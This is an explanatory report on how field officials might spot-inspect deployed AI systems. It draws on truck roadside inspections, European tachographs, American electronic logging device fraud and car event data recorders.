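# Spot inspection of deployed AI systems by field officials

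## Roadside inspection and what an outside official can see of an AI system

In a spot inspection of a deployed AI system, a public official briefly checks the system in ordinary use, at a time the operator does not choose. These field officials, such as police officers, transport inspectors and labour inspectors, check many businesses and are not AI specialists. Such inspections are still mostly an idea for AI, but they are routine for trucks. An officer stops a truck, looks it over, reads the driver's hours from a record in the cab and decides whether it may drive on, all without help from the company that built it. About 4 million of these inspections take place in North America every year, according to the *Inspections* page of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which writes the common procedure for Canada, Mexico and the United States. How much of the method would carry over to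 AI depends on what the officer relies on at the roadside.

### The roadside truck inspection

Truck inspections are not random. CVSA's *Level VIII Electronic Inspection FAQs* acknowledge that a driver whose route passes an inspection site is more likely to be inspected, and officers often choose vehicles manually. Other inspections start with something an officer saw on the road. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States, counted 593,547 inspections in 2023 that began with traffic enforcement, about a fifth of the total. FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) lists moving violations in some 358,000 of them. Officers also go to places where they expect to find problems. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported 8,215 inspections across 26 states and the District of Columbia during a three-day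 operation along major freight corridors and at other high-risk places.

Under CVSA's *North American Standard Level I Inspection Procedure* (2010), the officer finds a spot that is paved, level, away from traffic and strong enough to bear the vehicle before approaching the truck. The officer checks the driver's licence, medical certificate, seat belt and record of duty status, which logs when the driver drove and rested, and looks for alcohol and drugs. European trucks keep a similar record on a tachograph. The officer also inspects the vehicle's brakes, steering, suspension, frame, fuel and exhaust systems, tyres, wheels, lights, couplings and cargo fastenings. This includes getting under the truck to measure how far the pushrods that apply the air brakes travel.

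That is the full inspection, Level I. An officer who cannot measure enough of the pushrods must record a Level II instead. CVSA's *All Inspection Levels* defines eight levels, and FMCSA's figures for 2023 show roughly how officers use the first six.

| Level | What the officer examines | US inspections, 2023 | Share with at least one out-of-service violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Driver and whole vehicle, including the underside | 839,638 | 27.5% |
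| II | Driver and vehicle, without going underneath | 1,057,511 | 27.4% |
| III | Driver, papers and hours only | 1,011,089 | 6.3% |
| IV | One particular item, usually for a study | 5,867 | 20.6% |
| V | Vehicle only, with no driver present | 96,326 | 4.9% |
| VI | Certain radioactive shipments | 1,471 | 0.3% |

Officers who inspect a truck without going under it find a serious violation about as often as those who do go under it. This doesn't show that the underside is irrelevant, since officers choose the level of inspection and may stop at a walk-around when a defect is already obvious. Still, much is visible from the outside, at least on a truck. Levels II and III, in which no one goes under the vehicle, together accounted for about 60 percent of the inspections that found an out-of-service violation in 2023.

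Level VII covers local programmes, such as those for school buses and taxis. Level VIII is the closest thing in trucking to a software inspection. The truck would send its data wirelessly while moving. According to CVSA's *History of Level VIII Electronic Inspection Program*, CVSA received the proposal in 2014, defined the level in 2017, and then put it on hold because the technology did not exist; a trial began in March 2024. Nine carriers volunteered for the early phases, and violations did not affect their records. The data would include the truck's position, the driver's identity and licence, hours of service, registration and operating authority. With no officer beside the truck, the inspection would not cover brakes or tyres.

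The officer judges the findings against written criteria, which can be precise. For example, a vehicle goes out of service if 20 percent or more of its brakes are defective. A truck and trailer on five axles has ten brakes, so two defective ones are enough, and CVSA keeps the threshold at two even when the officer could not measure one of the axles. In 4,021 inspections during an unannounced brake check in April 2026, 313 vehicles met this criterion, according to CDLLife's *More than 4,000 commercial vehicles inspected during surprise CVSA brake blitz* (2026).

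An out-of-service order immediately bars the vehicle or driver from further travel until someone corrects the violation. A truck with two bad brakes, for example, stays where it is until a mechanic repairs them. A vehicle with no critical violations in a Level I or Level V inspection can get a CVSA decal.

The most recent American count is 3,172,123 roadside inspections, apparently for 2025, although the source, FMCSA's statistics page *Welcome to A&I* (updated July 2026), does not label the year. In fiscal 2024, the last full year in FMCSA's *Motor Carrier Safety Progress Report* (2025), officers ordered 24.1 percent of the trucks and 6.1 percent of the truck drivers they examined out of service. The truck rate for the first half of fiscal 2025 was 24.2 percent. The truck rate does not measure the share of all American trucks that are unsafe, because officers pick trucks partly on suspicion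 and the rate leaves out inspections that covered only the driver. CVSA (2025) reports a vehicle rate of 18.1 percent (10,148 vehicles in 56,178 inspections) for the three-day International Roadcheck of May 2025, which also covered Canada and Mexico. That rate is not comparable with FMCSA's because it is a share of all inspections.

FMCSA and the states also conduct investigations, which go deeper than roadside inspections. They carried out 12,329 in 2023, or roughly one for every 244 roadside inspections. Most were of trucking and bus companies, with a focus on those they considered high-risk. Roadside inspection is broad and shallow by design. There are some 13,600 inspectors, not all of them full-time, for what FMCSA's *Budget Fiscal Year 2027* puts at roughly 15 million large trucks and buses.

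### What the officer relies on

Roadside inspection depends first on the truck being a physical object in a public place. The officer can find it without asking anyone and can look directly at the thing that might hurt somebody. Written criteria determine whether the truck passes, so a state trooper doesn't need to be a brake engineer, and two troopers should reach the same answer. The officer can also read a standard record in a familiar format, and can keep the truck from leaving.

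Officers catch some of the drivers who falsify their logs. False duty records were the third most common driver violation in 2023, with 60,442 citations. In another 20,504 cases, the electronic logging device could not transfer its records. Inspections can still work despite some of these failures because the officer can compare the record with the driver and the vehicle.

### Where an AI system differs

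An AI system often involves two companies. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it in its own work. Similarly, a truck has a manufacturer and a carrier, but the manufacturer has little to do with the truck after the sale, whereas an AI provider may keep running the system for as long as the deployer uses it.

A driverless truck and a program that ranks job applicants show how widely AI systems can differ. In the truck, an automated driving system made up of hardware and software does the work of the human driver. The provider is the company that built the driving system and the deployer is the freight company, though one firm can be both. In the ranking program, the deployer is an employer who submits applications to the provider's software. The software returns a score for each application, and the scores determine who gets an interview.

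Most of the conditions that make a roadside inspection possible still hold for a driverless truck. It travels on a public road, its brakes fall under the same 20 percent rule, and an officer who finds a defect can hold it there. But the officer has no driver to question or licence to examine, and nothing on the Level I list covers the software that drives the truck. CVSA has drawn up a separate inspection for driverless trucks, which takes place before departure.

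The employer's ranking program has almost none of the features that make a truck practical to inspect at the roadside. A labour inspector who visits the employer's office will find a browser window. The model, the trained core of the system, runs on a server that may be in another country, and the provider can replace the model overnight. A truck that passed inspection on Monday is the same truck on Friday, apart from wear, but a finding about last week's version of the program may not hold for this week's, and the employer may not know that anything has changed.

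AI also has no obvious counterpart to the brake rule. Many countries forbid discrimination in hiring, but a biased ranking usually becomes visible only across many applicants, so an inspector cannot detect it from a single score. The situation with records is a little better, since most software automatically keeps some kind of log, a time-stamped record of events, as it runs. But AI systems do not yet keep logs in a common format that an officer could open and understand at any deployer's premises.

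Stopping the system is also awkward, even if the inspector has the legal power to do it. If the inspector makes one employer switch the program off, the same model keeps ranking applicants for the provider's other customers. An order against the provider would stop it for all of them, including those whose use was harmless. An out-of-service order takes only one truck off the road, which is a large part of why a government can leave the decision to an officer at the roadside.

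Copies of the same version of a program are identical, so an official can learn about thousands of them by testing one, while an officer who checks one truck's brakes learns nothing about another's. An official can also ask a program the same question a hundred times with little effort. However, deployers often add their own instructions, data and cut-off scores, and a test of one copy applies to the others only as far as they are alike.

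### Levels of access

How much an official can learn about an AI system depends on the access they have. Black-box access lets an official only give the system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's code, its internal activity and its weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Under intermediate arrangements, a provider hands over documents or some of the internal information.

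An official works *without privileged access* when they can only watch the system in operation, read the records that the law makes readable, and ask the system questions. This is close to black-box access, but wider because it includes those records. For some systems it is also narrower, since an officer beside a driverless truck can watch what it does but cannot easily test how it responds to a situation the officer chooses. The official may still rely on something the provider did earlier. For example, an officer can read a truck's log at the roadside because a law required the manufacturer of the logging device to make that possible.

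No country appears to run a general programme of spot inspections of AI systems, in which field officials make short, unscheduled checks on whatever systems they find in use. A regulator in a single sector could be doing something similar under another name. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises on technology policy, does not suggest that the United States was close to starting such a programme. It cites experts who find that regulators' tools and capacities have not kept pace with AI, and notes that several federal authorities say the opacity of automated systems makes it hard to judge whether they are lawful. The same authorities add that the inner workings are sometimes unclear even to the developer, in which case white-box access would not necessarily give an inspector the answer either.

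Proposals for checking AI systems in use take four broad approaches. The first is to require a protected recorder in important AI systems and have officers read it, much as they read a truck driver's recorded hours. The second is for officials to test the system from outside by sending it inputs and judging its outputs. The third is to judge a system by how it behaves in public, as police judge drivers by their driving. The fourth is to leave the work to specialists with deeper access, on the grounds that all the other checks are too shallow or too easy to cheat.

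## Recorders that officers can read at the roadside: tachographs

The main attraction of the first approach, the mandatory recorder, is that an officer can check what a truck did over the previous weeks as well as its condition that day. The officer doesn't have to take the operator's word for what the machine did, or know much about how it works.

The tachograph is the best working example of a recorder that officers can read at the roadside. According to the European Commission's *Tachograph* page, new goods vehicles of more than 3.5 tonnes and new passenger vehicles that carry more than nine people, including the driver, must have one. It records driving, other work, breaks and rest so that officers can enforce the EU's limits on driving hours, which are meant to prevent fatigue and keep competition between hauliers fair. A tachograph runs all the time, so an officer can read it when nothing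 has gone wrong, whereas a crash recorder keeps only the seconds around an impact.

### From paper disc to smart tachograph

The tachographs that became compulsory in 1986 drew their record on a paper disc. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the main tachograph law, still covers them. The driver writes a name, the date, the places, the registration number and the odometer readings on the disc by hand. The device's case is sealed, and opening it leaves a mark on the disc. But the driver handles the disc every day, and only the handwriting links it to a person.

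The digital tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles from May 2006, replaced the disc with an electronic memory and a personal smart card for each driver. The EU updated the rules in 2009, partly to prevent fraud, according to *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* (2017), a report by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The device still relied on a single sensor to detect motion, so anyone who could corrupt that sensor's signal could make a moving truck look parked. Officers also had to stop a truck before they could read its tachograph.

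The smart tachograph of 2019 dealt with both problems. A satellite receiver gave it a second source of motion data, and a radio link let officers query it as the truck went by. The first version was vulnerable because it could not authenticate the satellite signal. Version 2, from 2023, can check that the signal comes from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. It also automatically records border crossings, which drivers had previously entered by hand.

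This fix arrived late because Galileo's authentication service was not operational by August 2023. The first version 2 tachographs were therefore installed in trucks without it and needed a later workshop visit to switch it on. This information and the dates below come from the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, a guide for officers by CORTE (an enforcement body), ETF (a union body), IRU (an industry body) and SQUARIS (a consultancy).

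| Device | Compulsory in new vehicles from | What it added | Last date in international traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue | 1986 | Continuous record on a paper disc | 31 December 2024 |
| Digital | 1 May 2006 | Electronic memory, personal driver card | 31 December 2024 |
| Smart, version 1 | 15 June 2019 | Satellite position, second source for motion, radio check | 18 August 2025 |
| Smart, version 2 | 21 August 2023 | Authenticated satellite signal, automatic border records, driving times by radio | None set |

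### Cards, seals and signatures

The vehicle unit, the part of the tachograph that the driver sees, is a box in the cab with a processor, memory, clock, printer, display and two card slots. A motion sensor connected to the gearbox sends it speed and distance data. The unit stores the truck's speed for every second of at least the last 24 hours of driving, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/502* (2018), and keeps at least a year of position records.

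Smart cards control who can do what with a tachograph. The driver card identifies the driver and stores at least 56 days of activity. Drivers may hold only one, and national authorities check each other's registers before issuing a card. A haulier's company card gives access to that company's own data. Workshop staff need a workshop card, valid for at most a year, to calibrate the device. The officer carries a control card, which gives access to the data stored in the vehicle unit and on the driver's card. Since the end of 2024, officers have been able to check the current day and the 56 days before it, twice the earlier period.

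The law requires the data an officer downloads to carry a digital signature. The device computes the signature from the data using a secret key, and the officer's software checks it with a matching public key. If someone later changes two hours of driving to rest in the file, the signature no longer matches, and nobody can compute a valid new one without the secret key. An officer can therefore trust a file even if the person handing it over has a motive to alter it.

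The signature cannot show whether the record was true in the first place. If the motion sensor indicates that a moving truck is standing still, the vehicle unit signs that data like any other. Much of the rest of the system protects the information before the device signs it. Approved workshops seal the connections that someone could tamper with, including the one between the sensor and the gearbox. Encryption protects the sensor's messages on their way to the vehicle unit. If the unit's clock differs from satellite time by more than a minute, the device records a "time conflict" and corrects the clock.

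Manufacturers and workshops need checking too. Under the current law, as consolidated at the end of 2024 (European Union, 2024), a manufacturer needs three certificates before it can sell a tachograph, covering security, function and compatibility with other manufacturers' cards and equipment. A body designated by the Commission issues the security certificate. Manufacturers must keep testing for vulnerabilities at least every two years, and the certification body also tries to exploit known ones. A manufacturer must notify the approval authority before changing the software.

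Workshops inspect each tachograph at least every two years, looking for broken seals and traces of manipulation devices. The authorities audit the workshops, and must give at least a tenth of them an unannounced technical audit each year. Officers at the roadside don't see these checks, but they are a large part of why a short look at a tachograph's screen can be useful.

### A truck passes an antenna

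To query a version 2 tachograph in an approaching truck, an officer beside a main road points a reader, hand-held or on a tripod, at the centre of the windscreen, where the truck's antenna usually sits. The reader sends the query over a short-range radio link at 5.8 gigahertz. An officer can also do this from a moving patrol car.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), a truck's vehicle unit refreshes a small packet of data every 60 seconds, encrypts it and stores it in the radio module's memory. The module transmits only when an official reader requests the data. The truck drives on after sending the packet, and the officer's equipment uses a control card to decrypt the data and verify that they are genuine.

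The first smart tachograph sends 19 items of data, and version 2, the current one, sends 25, none of which identifies the driver. The original 19 include the registration number, the current speed, the dates of the last two calibrations, and yes-or-no fields showing whether a valid driver card is in the slot, whether someone inserted a card while the truck was moving, and whether the motion sensor and the satellite receiver have disagreed. They also include the number of power supply failures in the last ten days and the time of the last recorded attempt to breach the device's security. The six newer items are the time of the last authenticated position and five figures for driving time: continuous, two daily maximums, weekly and fortnightly.

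The officer may see, for example, that the truck is moving without a valid driver card and that the tachograph has lost power four times since last week, which is enough to pull the truck over. The specification does not define which combinations should lead to a stop, so each authority sets its own criteria. By contrast, inspectors across North America share the same brake rule.

The officer must delete the data within three hours unless they point to possible manipulation or misuse of the tachograph. If the roadside check does not confirm the suspicion, the officer must delete those data too. The radio reading can never lead automatically to a fine.

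Once the truck has stopped, the officer inserts the control card, downloads the records, and examines the driver's card and any printouts and manual entries from the last 56 days. An officer with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can send the truck to an authorised workshop, which tests the calibration and searches for manipulation devices. If the workshop finds one, officers can take it as evidence, along with the vehicle unit and the driver card.

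### Screening is not inspection

The Commission's 2016 specification states that the radio check serves "only as a pre-filter" and does not replace the formal inspection. It is a quick screening test, used only to decide which vehicles get a full inspection. Such a test can make a fair number of mistakes and still be worth using, provided that nobody treats its result as final.

Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 passing trucks are breaking a rule. The radio check flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 trucks that are following the rules. Officers who stop all 135 flagged trucks find 40 offenders, almost six times the seven or so they would find by stopping 135 trucks at random. But about 70 percent of the drivers they stop have done nothing wrong, and automatic fines would have punished all of those drivers.

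The ten offenders who got through are harder to deal with, because they may not be a random ten. A truck sends a warning only if its tachograph has detected something, so a truck with an undetectable manipulation device would send a clean packet every time. Officers who stopped only flagged trucks would never catch its driver. The law explicitly keeps random roadside checks alongside the radio readings, and the system probably couldn't do without them.

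A truck may also send no signal. Analogue and first-generation digital tachographs have no radio link, so the device may just be old. Or someone may have disconnected or covered the antenna, which is itself a violation. Because of deadlines for replacing older devices, since August 2025 every heavy truck registered in the EU and working outside its home country should respond, and an officer has good reason to stop one that doesn't. A truck that stays in its own country may still lawfully have an older tachograph.

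### Use, gaps and results

Lawmakers first planned a much slower rollout. Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, records that the 2014 agreement gave hauliers in international transport 15 years to fit smart tachographs to existing vehicles. For a similar period, member states did not have to give officers readers. A later reform brought both dates forward. Even so, states did not have to have equipment to read the radio link until August 2024, five years after new trucks began carrying it.

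Some countries started early. Dutch inspectors began using readers in August 2021, Poland followed that November and Germany in April 2022, according to trans.iNFO's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (2024). When the deadline arrived, the Hungarian police had no readers, and Lithuania expected its first in early 2025. Finland had about one device per control station, and Catalonia had eight. The law requires states to equip their officers only "to an appropriate extent", so a country with a handful of readers may well be complying.

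Hauliers have had firmer deadlines. International trucks and buses with analogue or older digital devices had to change to version 2 of the smart tachograph by the end of 2024. Those with version 1 had until 18 August 2025. EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport* (2025) describes this deadline as matching the normal two-year cycle of tachograph inspections. Since 1 July 2026, vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders for payment have also needed version 2.

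Germany checks large numbers of vehicles by radio. According to trans.iNFO (2025), the country's Federal Office for Logistics and Mobility (BALM) made 750,000 remote checks in 2023 and a million more between January and October 2024. BALM puts the total for 2024 at more than 1.25 million. By comparison, officers across the United States carry out a little over 3 million roadside inspections a year. However, the German figures count readings, which do little for road safety unless someone acts on them.

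Judging the method requires knowing how often flagged trucks had violations, compared with trucks stopped at random in the same places. Such figures are scarce, but Bulgaria has published some that come close. Its Ministry of Transport reports in *Road Transport Administration Begins Remote Tachograph Monitoring Using New Devices* (2026) that inspectors with access to seven antennas examined 108 trucks and buses over two days in February and March 2026. They found 27 violations, including 15 related to tachographs or drivers' hours.

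The ministry's figures don't establish its conclusion that the antennas make inspections significantly more effective. One vehicle can have several violations, and the ministry doesn't say how many of the 108 the antennas had flagged or compare the results with random stops. Some of the 15 violations, such as a missing printout or a driver's failure to make manual entries, would not appear in the radio packet. Inspectors must have found those after the vehicle had stopped, which is consistent with using the antennas as a pre-filter but tells us little about how well they filter.

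### Tampering

It is hard to say how many European tachographs have been manipulated, because counts miss the best manipulation. The Bulgarian ministry lists mostly simple tachograph offences. Drivers had no card in the device, used someone else's card or had skipped a required inspection. The list does not mention any manipulation devices. Two days of checks in three regions can't show that such devices are rare, but they illustrate that much cheating needs no technical skill.

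The countermeasures target everyone who might gain from false records. A driver can't lawfully hold two cards, and a haulier may not offer incentives that could encourage misuse. Member states must ban making, advertising, selling and using manipulation devices, and must guard against conflicts of interest between workshops and the hauliers who pay them. Records would still be false if an honest driver relied on a dishonest workshop or a compromised device.

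### American logging devices

The United States requires most truck drivers who keep duty records to use an electronic logging device (ELD). Much as in Europe, the device follows technical specifications and produces a standard file that officers read at the roadside. The main difference is who certifies the device. Heavy Duty Trucking explains that the United States chose to let manufacturers certify their own products, while Canada requires certification by an independent third party.

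ELDs replaced paper logs that drivers could easily falsify, but they did not end falsification. Some carriers assign a driver's extra hours to an invented co-driver. Some of the companies that sell the devices also appear to have helped, which is more troubling for the idea of a protected recorder. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports FMCSA's allegations against several providers. Carriers could allegedly call a support line to have driving time erased and rest periods created while the truck was on the road. Some providers allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Others allegedly produced records in which trucks reached 130 miles per hour, because covering the same distance faster makes the driving time look shorter.

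An officer can do everything right and still get a false log of this kind. The reader works and the file arrives in the correct format, but the company that built the recorder has falsified the contents. Impossible speeds would expose some of these logs, but only if an officer or a program compared distance with time.

FMCSA has tightened the scheme in steps. In December 2025 it announced new vetting for devices before they join its public list. CDLLife (2025) describes an initial review of contact information, technical specifications and pictures of the device, followed by a cross-check against other applications and revoked devices. The cross-check responded to a weakness in self-certification, which the agency acknowledged had let companies register non-compliant devices and put revoked ones back on the list, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. The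 overhaul did not introduce third-party certification, as Lockridge (2025) noted in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*.

The largest removal from the list so far came on 12 November 2026, when FMCSA revoked 121 devices and providers withdrew another 12. Carriers have 60 days to replace a revoked device, after which their drivers risk an out-of-service order, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). Carriers therefore bear much of the cost of a bad device, even if they chose it in good faith from the government's list.

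Revoking a device's registration may not take its software out of use. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) describes research by the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, which found that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software platforms. If so, a fault or back door in one product could remain in others sold under different names.

The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, now wants independent certification too. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the group made six recommendations in November and believes FMCSA could carry out three of them relatively quickly without new regulations. The group cites a CVSA analysis in which fleets with ELD tampering violations had a 56 percent higher rate of reportable crashes. A company that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes,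 so tampering may not have caused the extra crashes. The finding still suggests that a tampering violation is a good reason to look more closely at the rest of the fleet.

Further changes are likely. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA's Barrs*, reported in late October that the agency was looking at how it oversees ELDs, and FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers' ELDs* refers to a proposed rulemaking in November 2026. As of mid-November, manufacturers were still certifying their own devices. *Rescinding the Requirement for Electronic Logging Device Operator's Manual* (2026), a rule that FMCSA completed this year, ended drivers' duty to carry the device's manual as of 22 July.

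Independent certification would probably help, but a certifier tests a device at only one point in time. A provider that can edit logs over a support line can pass the test and start editing afterwards, unless the certifier returns or the design makes such edits impossible. Europe tries to close this gap with repeat testing, advance notice of software changes and signed downloads, but there are no comparable fraud rates to show how much better this works.

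### What an AI recorder could copy

A government could write much of what makes the tachograph work into a law on AI recorders. Someone other than the manufacturer approves the device, the officer has a key that the operator does not control, and the quick check discloses very little about people who have done nothing wrong. The duty to announce software changes in advance would be especially useful, because an AI provider can replace a model overnight. If the recorder showed which version was running, a labour inspector could compare it with a register of approved versions in a minute or two.

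The American experience may be the better guide to what would go wrong with AI inspections, because an AI provider, like an ELD provider, often keeps control of the product after the sale and can access its records remotely. Many AI products also run on the same few underlying models, so an order against one brand could leave the same fault in others.

A tachograph has another advantage that would be hard to reproduce in software. Driving always moves the truck, whether or not the driver wants a record, and a sealed sensor and a satellite receiver each detect that movement separately. A program that ranks job applicants produces no comparable movement for a separate sensor to detect. Its log usually comes from the program itself or from the provider's servers, and making the log tamper-evident would expose later changes but not an entry that was false from the start. A driverless truck is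 an easier case because an independent device could at least record where it went and how fast.

The biggest difference is in the rules. EU law limits drivers to 90 hours at the wheel in any two weeks. Lawmakers were concerned about tiredness, which no tachograph measures, so they limited hours instead because a device can easily count them and long hours make people tired.

Some rules for AI could take the same form. A recorder could show whether the employer used an approved version of the ranking program, whether logging ever stopped, whether a manager reviewed each rejection as the law required, and how long each review took. But most of what people want from AI systems, such as fair treatment or sound advice, has no agreed numerical measure. The link between longer reviews and fairer rankings is also much less clear than the link between longer rest and safer driving. An inspector could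 read that an applicant scored 41 against a cut-off of 50 and still not know whether the applicant deserved that score.

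## Recorders read after a crash: event data recorders

Unlike a tachograph, a car's event data recorder (EDR) keeps only the measurements from the seconds around a crash, so an officer who stops a car for a routine check will learn nothing from it. The design still has some appeal for AI because it is cheap and reveals very little about people who have had no accident.

### The American rule

The main US rule on EDRs is Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2006. It sets requirements for EDRs that manufacturers choose to install, but does not require them to install one. NHTSA proposed a mandate in 2012 but withdrew it in 2019 because almost every manufacturer was installing EDRs anyway (NHTSA, *Event Data Recorders*, 2024). NHTSA estimated that 99.5 percent of model year 2021 light vehicles had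 an EDR that met the rule.

Part 563 covers cars, light trucks and small buses that weigh no more than 3,855 kg fully loaded and 2,495 kg empty. It therefore excludes heavy trucks, as well as some large electric cars whose batteries make them too heavy.

The recorder measures continuously, overwriting old data in its temporary memory. It saves data permanently only when an air bag or a similar one-time restraint fires, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile. Even an emergency stop on a dry road slows a car by only about 5 km/h in that time, so the threshold mostly separates collisions from hard braking. A small capacitor keeps the recorder running if the crash cuts off the battery.

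Every EDR under the rule must record 15 items. They include the car's speed, the accelerator's position, whether the driver was pressing the brake and wearing a seat belt, when the front air bags fired, and how sharply the crash changed the car's speed. The last item is a yes-or-no entry showing whether the device finished writing the file. The rule covers other items, such as steering and anti-lock brake activity, only if the manufacturer chooses to record them.

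If an air bag fires, the recorder must lock the data so that no later event can overwrite them, but it may overwrite the record of a milder collision. The data must survive the standard front and side crash tests and stay readable for at least ten days afterwards, although the accelerator, engine speed and brake readings are exempt. The rule has no test for fire or flooding.

Manufacturers must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale within 90 days of the first sale of the vehicle. Outside investigators can therefore buy the tool and read the required data without asking the manufacturer for help after each crash. Other devices in a modern car are less open. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, note that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to obtain recorded data and special software to interpret them.

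### From 5 seconds to 20

NHTSA first proposed that EDRs record the 8 seconds before a crash, but after public comments it settled on 5 seconds, at two samples a second. In December 2024 it raised this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The change applies to speed, accelerator and brake, and to four optional channels: engine speed, steering, anti-lock brakes and stability control.

The number of samples per channel is the duration multiplied by the rate, plus one for the starting point. The old rule gives 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 samples and the new one 20 × 10 + 1 = 201. For an EDR that records all seven channels, the total rises from 77 samples to 1,407, which adds about 1.3 kilobytes per crash. A car at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres between samples under the old rule and less than 3 under the new one.

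Congress had told the agency in 2015 to work out how much recorded time investigators needed. Researchers at Virginia Tech examined EDR data from real crashes and found that the 5-second record began too late to show the driver starting to steer in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which the car left the road. They used recordings of everyday driving in instrumented cars to measure how long such manoeuvres last. To cover 90 percent of cases, a recorder would need to save about 12 seconds for rear-end crashes, 6 for cars leaving the road and up to 18.6 for intersections.

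Intersections are thus the main reason for choosing 20 seconds. NHTSA reports that 5 seconds of recording captures less than 1 percent of "total intersection event time", 15 seconds captures 50 percent and 20 seconds captures 95 percent. These figures make sense as the share of crossings that a recorder would capture from beginning to end, but not as shares of time, since 5 seconds is about a third of a 15-second crossing.

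The higher sampling rate also helps capture brief actions. A driver can press and release the brake in under half a second, and an EDR taking two samples a second may miss it. The channels are also not synchronised. A reading labelled one second before the crash may come from any point between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, so an investigator can't always tell whether the driver braked before or after steering. More frequent samples reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it.

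Manufacturers were mostly unconvinced. General Motors, which already recorded 8 seconds, considered that more than enough. SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, argued that the additional seconds would nearly always show a car driving normally. It also criticised the study for using older cars that lacked features such as automatic braking, and warned that testing a 20-second recorder would require a crash-test track more than 985 feet long. NHTSA replied that the car could idle for most of the 20 seconds.

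NHTSA could not estimate how many lives the extra data would save, but it had seen how EDR data from many cars could help. In 2010 it collected data from Toyota cars whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration, which helped it find the causes and support recalls. This use of recorders may be the most relevant to AI, because a fault in a product used by thousands of people is easier to recognise when every incident is recorded in the same format.

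### A voluntary rule and a later deadline

The longer recordings were to start with vehicles built from September 2027. SAE, Fiat Chrysler and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. They said that many EDRs would need more memory and larger capacitors, and that redesigning them partway through a model's life would be expensive. The Alliance added that manufacturers could disable EDRs until a redesign was feasible.

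In 2024 NHTSA found no compelling reason for a phase-in and said it did not share the concern about disabled recorders. It reversed both positions in its final rule, *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must now meet the new standard from September 2028, half from September 2029, three quarters from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. Half of the cars a large manufacturer builds in early 2030 may still record only 5 seconds, and investigators will come across both kinds of recorder for many years after that.

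The agency expects the delay to save the industry between $36 million and $90 million in total. It estimates that the upgrade will cost $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder, whereas the Alliance had estimated $5.40 per vehicle plus development costs. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that the upgrade required minor software changes and a little extra memory.

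The threat to disable EDRs was credible because Part 563 is voluntary. A manufacturer that finds the standard too demanding can lawfully leave the recorder out, and the agency then gets no data from those cars. An AI law that regulated recorders only where providers chose to include them would have the same weakness. The problem would probably be worse for AI, since a provider can remove a logging feature with an update.

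### Compulsory recorders in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) removed this option in the European Union by making EDRs compulsory. The technical requirements come mainly from *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), one of the international vehicle rules that the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers. The EU has applied them to new types of car and van since July 2022 and to all new cars and vans since July 2024.

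| | US Part 563 | UN Regulation No 160, as applied in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Is an EDR compulsory? | No | Yes, and it must be impossible to deactivate |
| What triggers a recording | A sudden change of speed, or an air bag or similar restraint firing | The same, plus any external device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet |
| Data before the crash | 5 seconds at 2 samples a second, rising to 20 seconds at 10 | 5 seconds at 2 samples a second |
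| Events in memory | Up to two | At least three |
| Status of driver-assistance systems | Optional | Compulsory where the car has them |

The pedestrian trigger addresses a serious gap. If a car of 1,800 kg travelling at 60 km/h hits a person of 75 kg, the impact slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h, well below the 8 km/h threshold. Unless an air bag fires, an American EDR may save nothing about a fatal collision. Commenters raised this problem with NHTSA, which replied that it was outside the scope of the 2024 rule. The UN rule only partly solves the problem because it does not require cars to have the external devices.

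A proposal that went before a UN working group in April 2026 would go further. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, recorders would capture more collisions with pedestrians and cyclists and sample data at higher rates, and a demand for emergency braking would trigger a recording. The recorder would also save warnings given to a distracted driver up to 240 seconds before a collision. Countries could stop accepting approvals under older versions of the regulation from September 2031, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

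European EDRs are far less open to roadside inspection than tachographs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) requires manufacturers to make the data available through the car's standard diagnostic port, or by direct connection if the crash has destroyed the port. It prohibits wireless access and access through any connection that someone could reach without tools or without unlocking the car.

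Vehicle inspectors have one task, to check that the recorder works. The regulation requires that a periodic roadworthiness test can verify the EDR's warning signal and, where the car allows it, the integrity of its software. Inspectors can do this without reading any crash data. A labour inspector could make a similar check on an AI recorder during a short visit, to find out at least whether there would be a record if something went wrong later.

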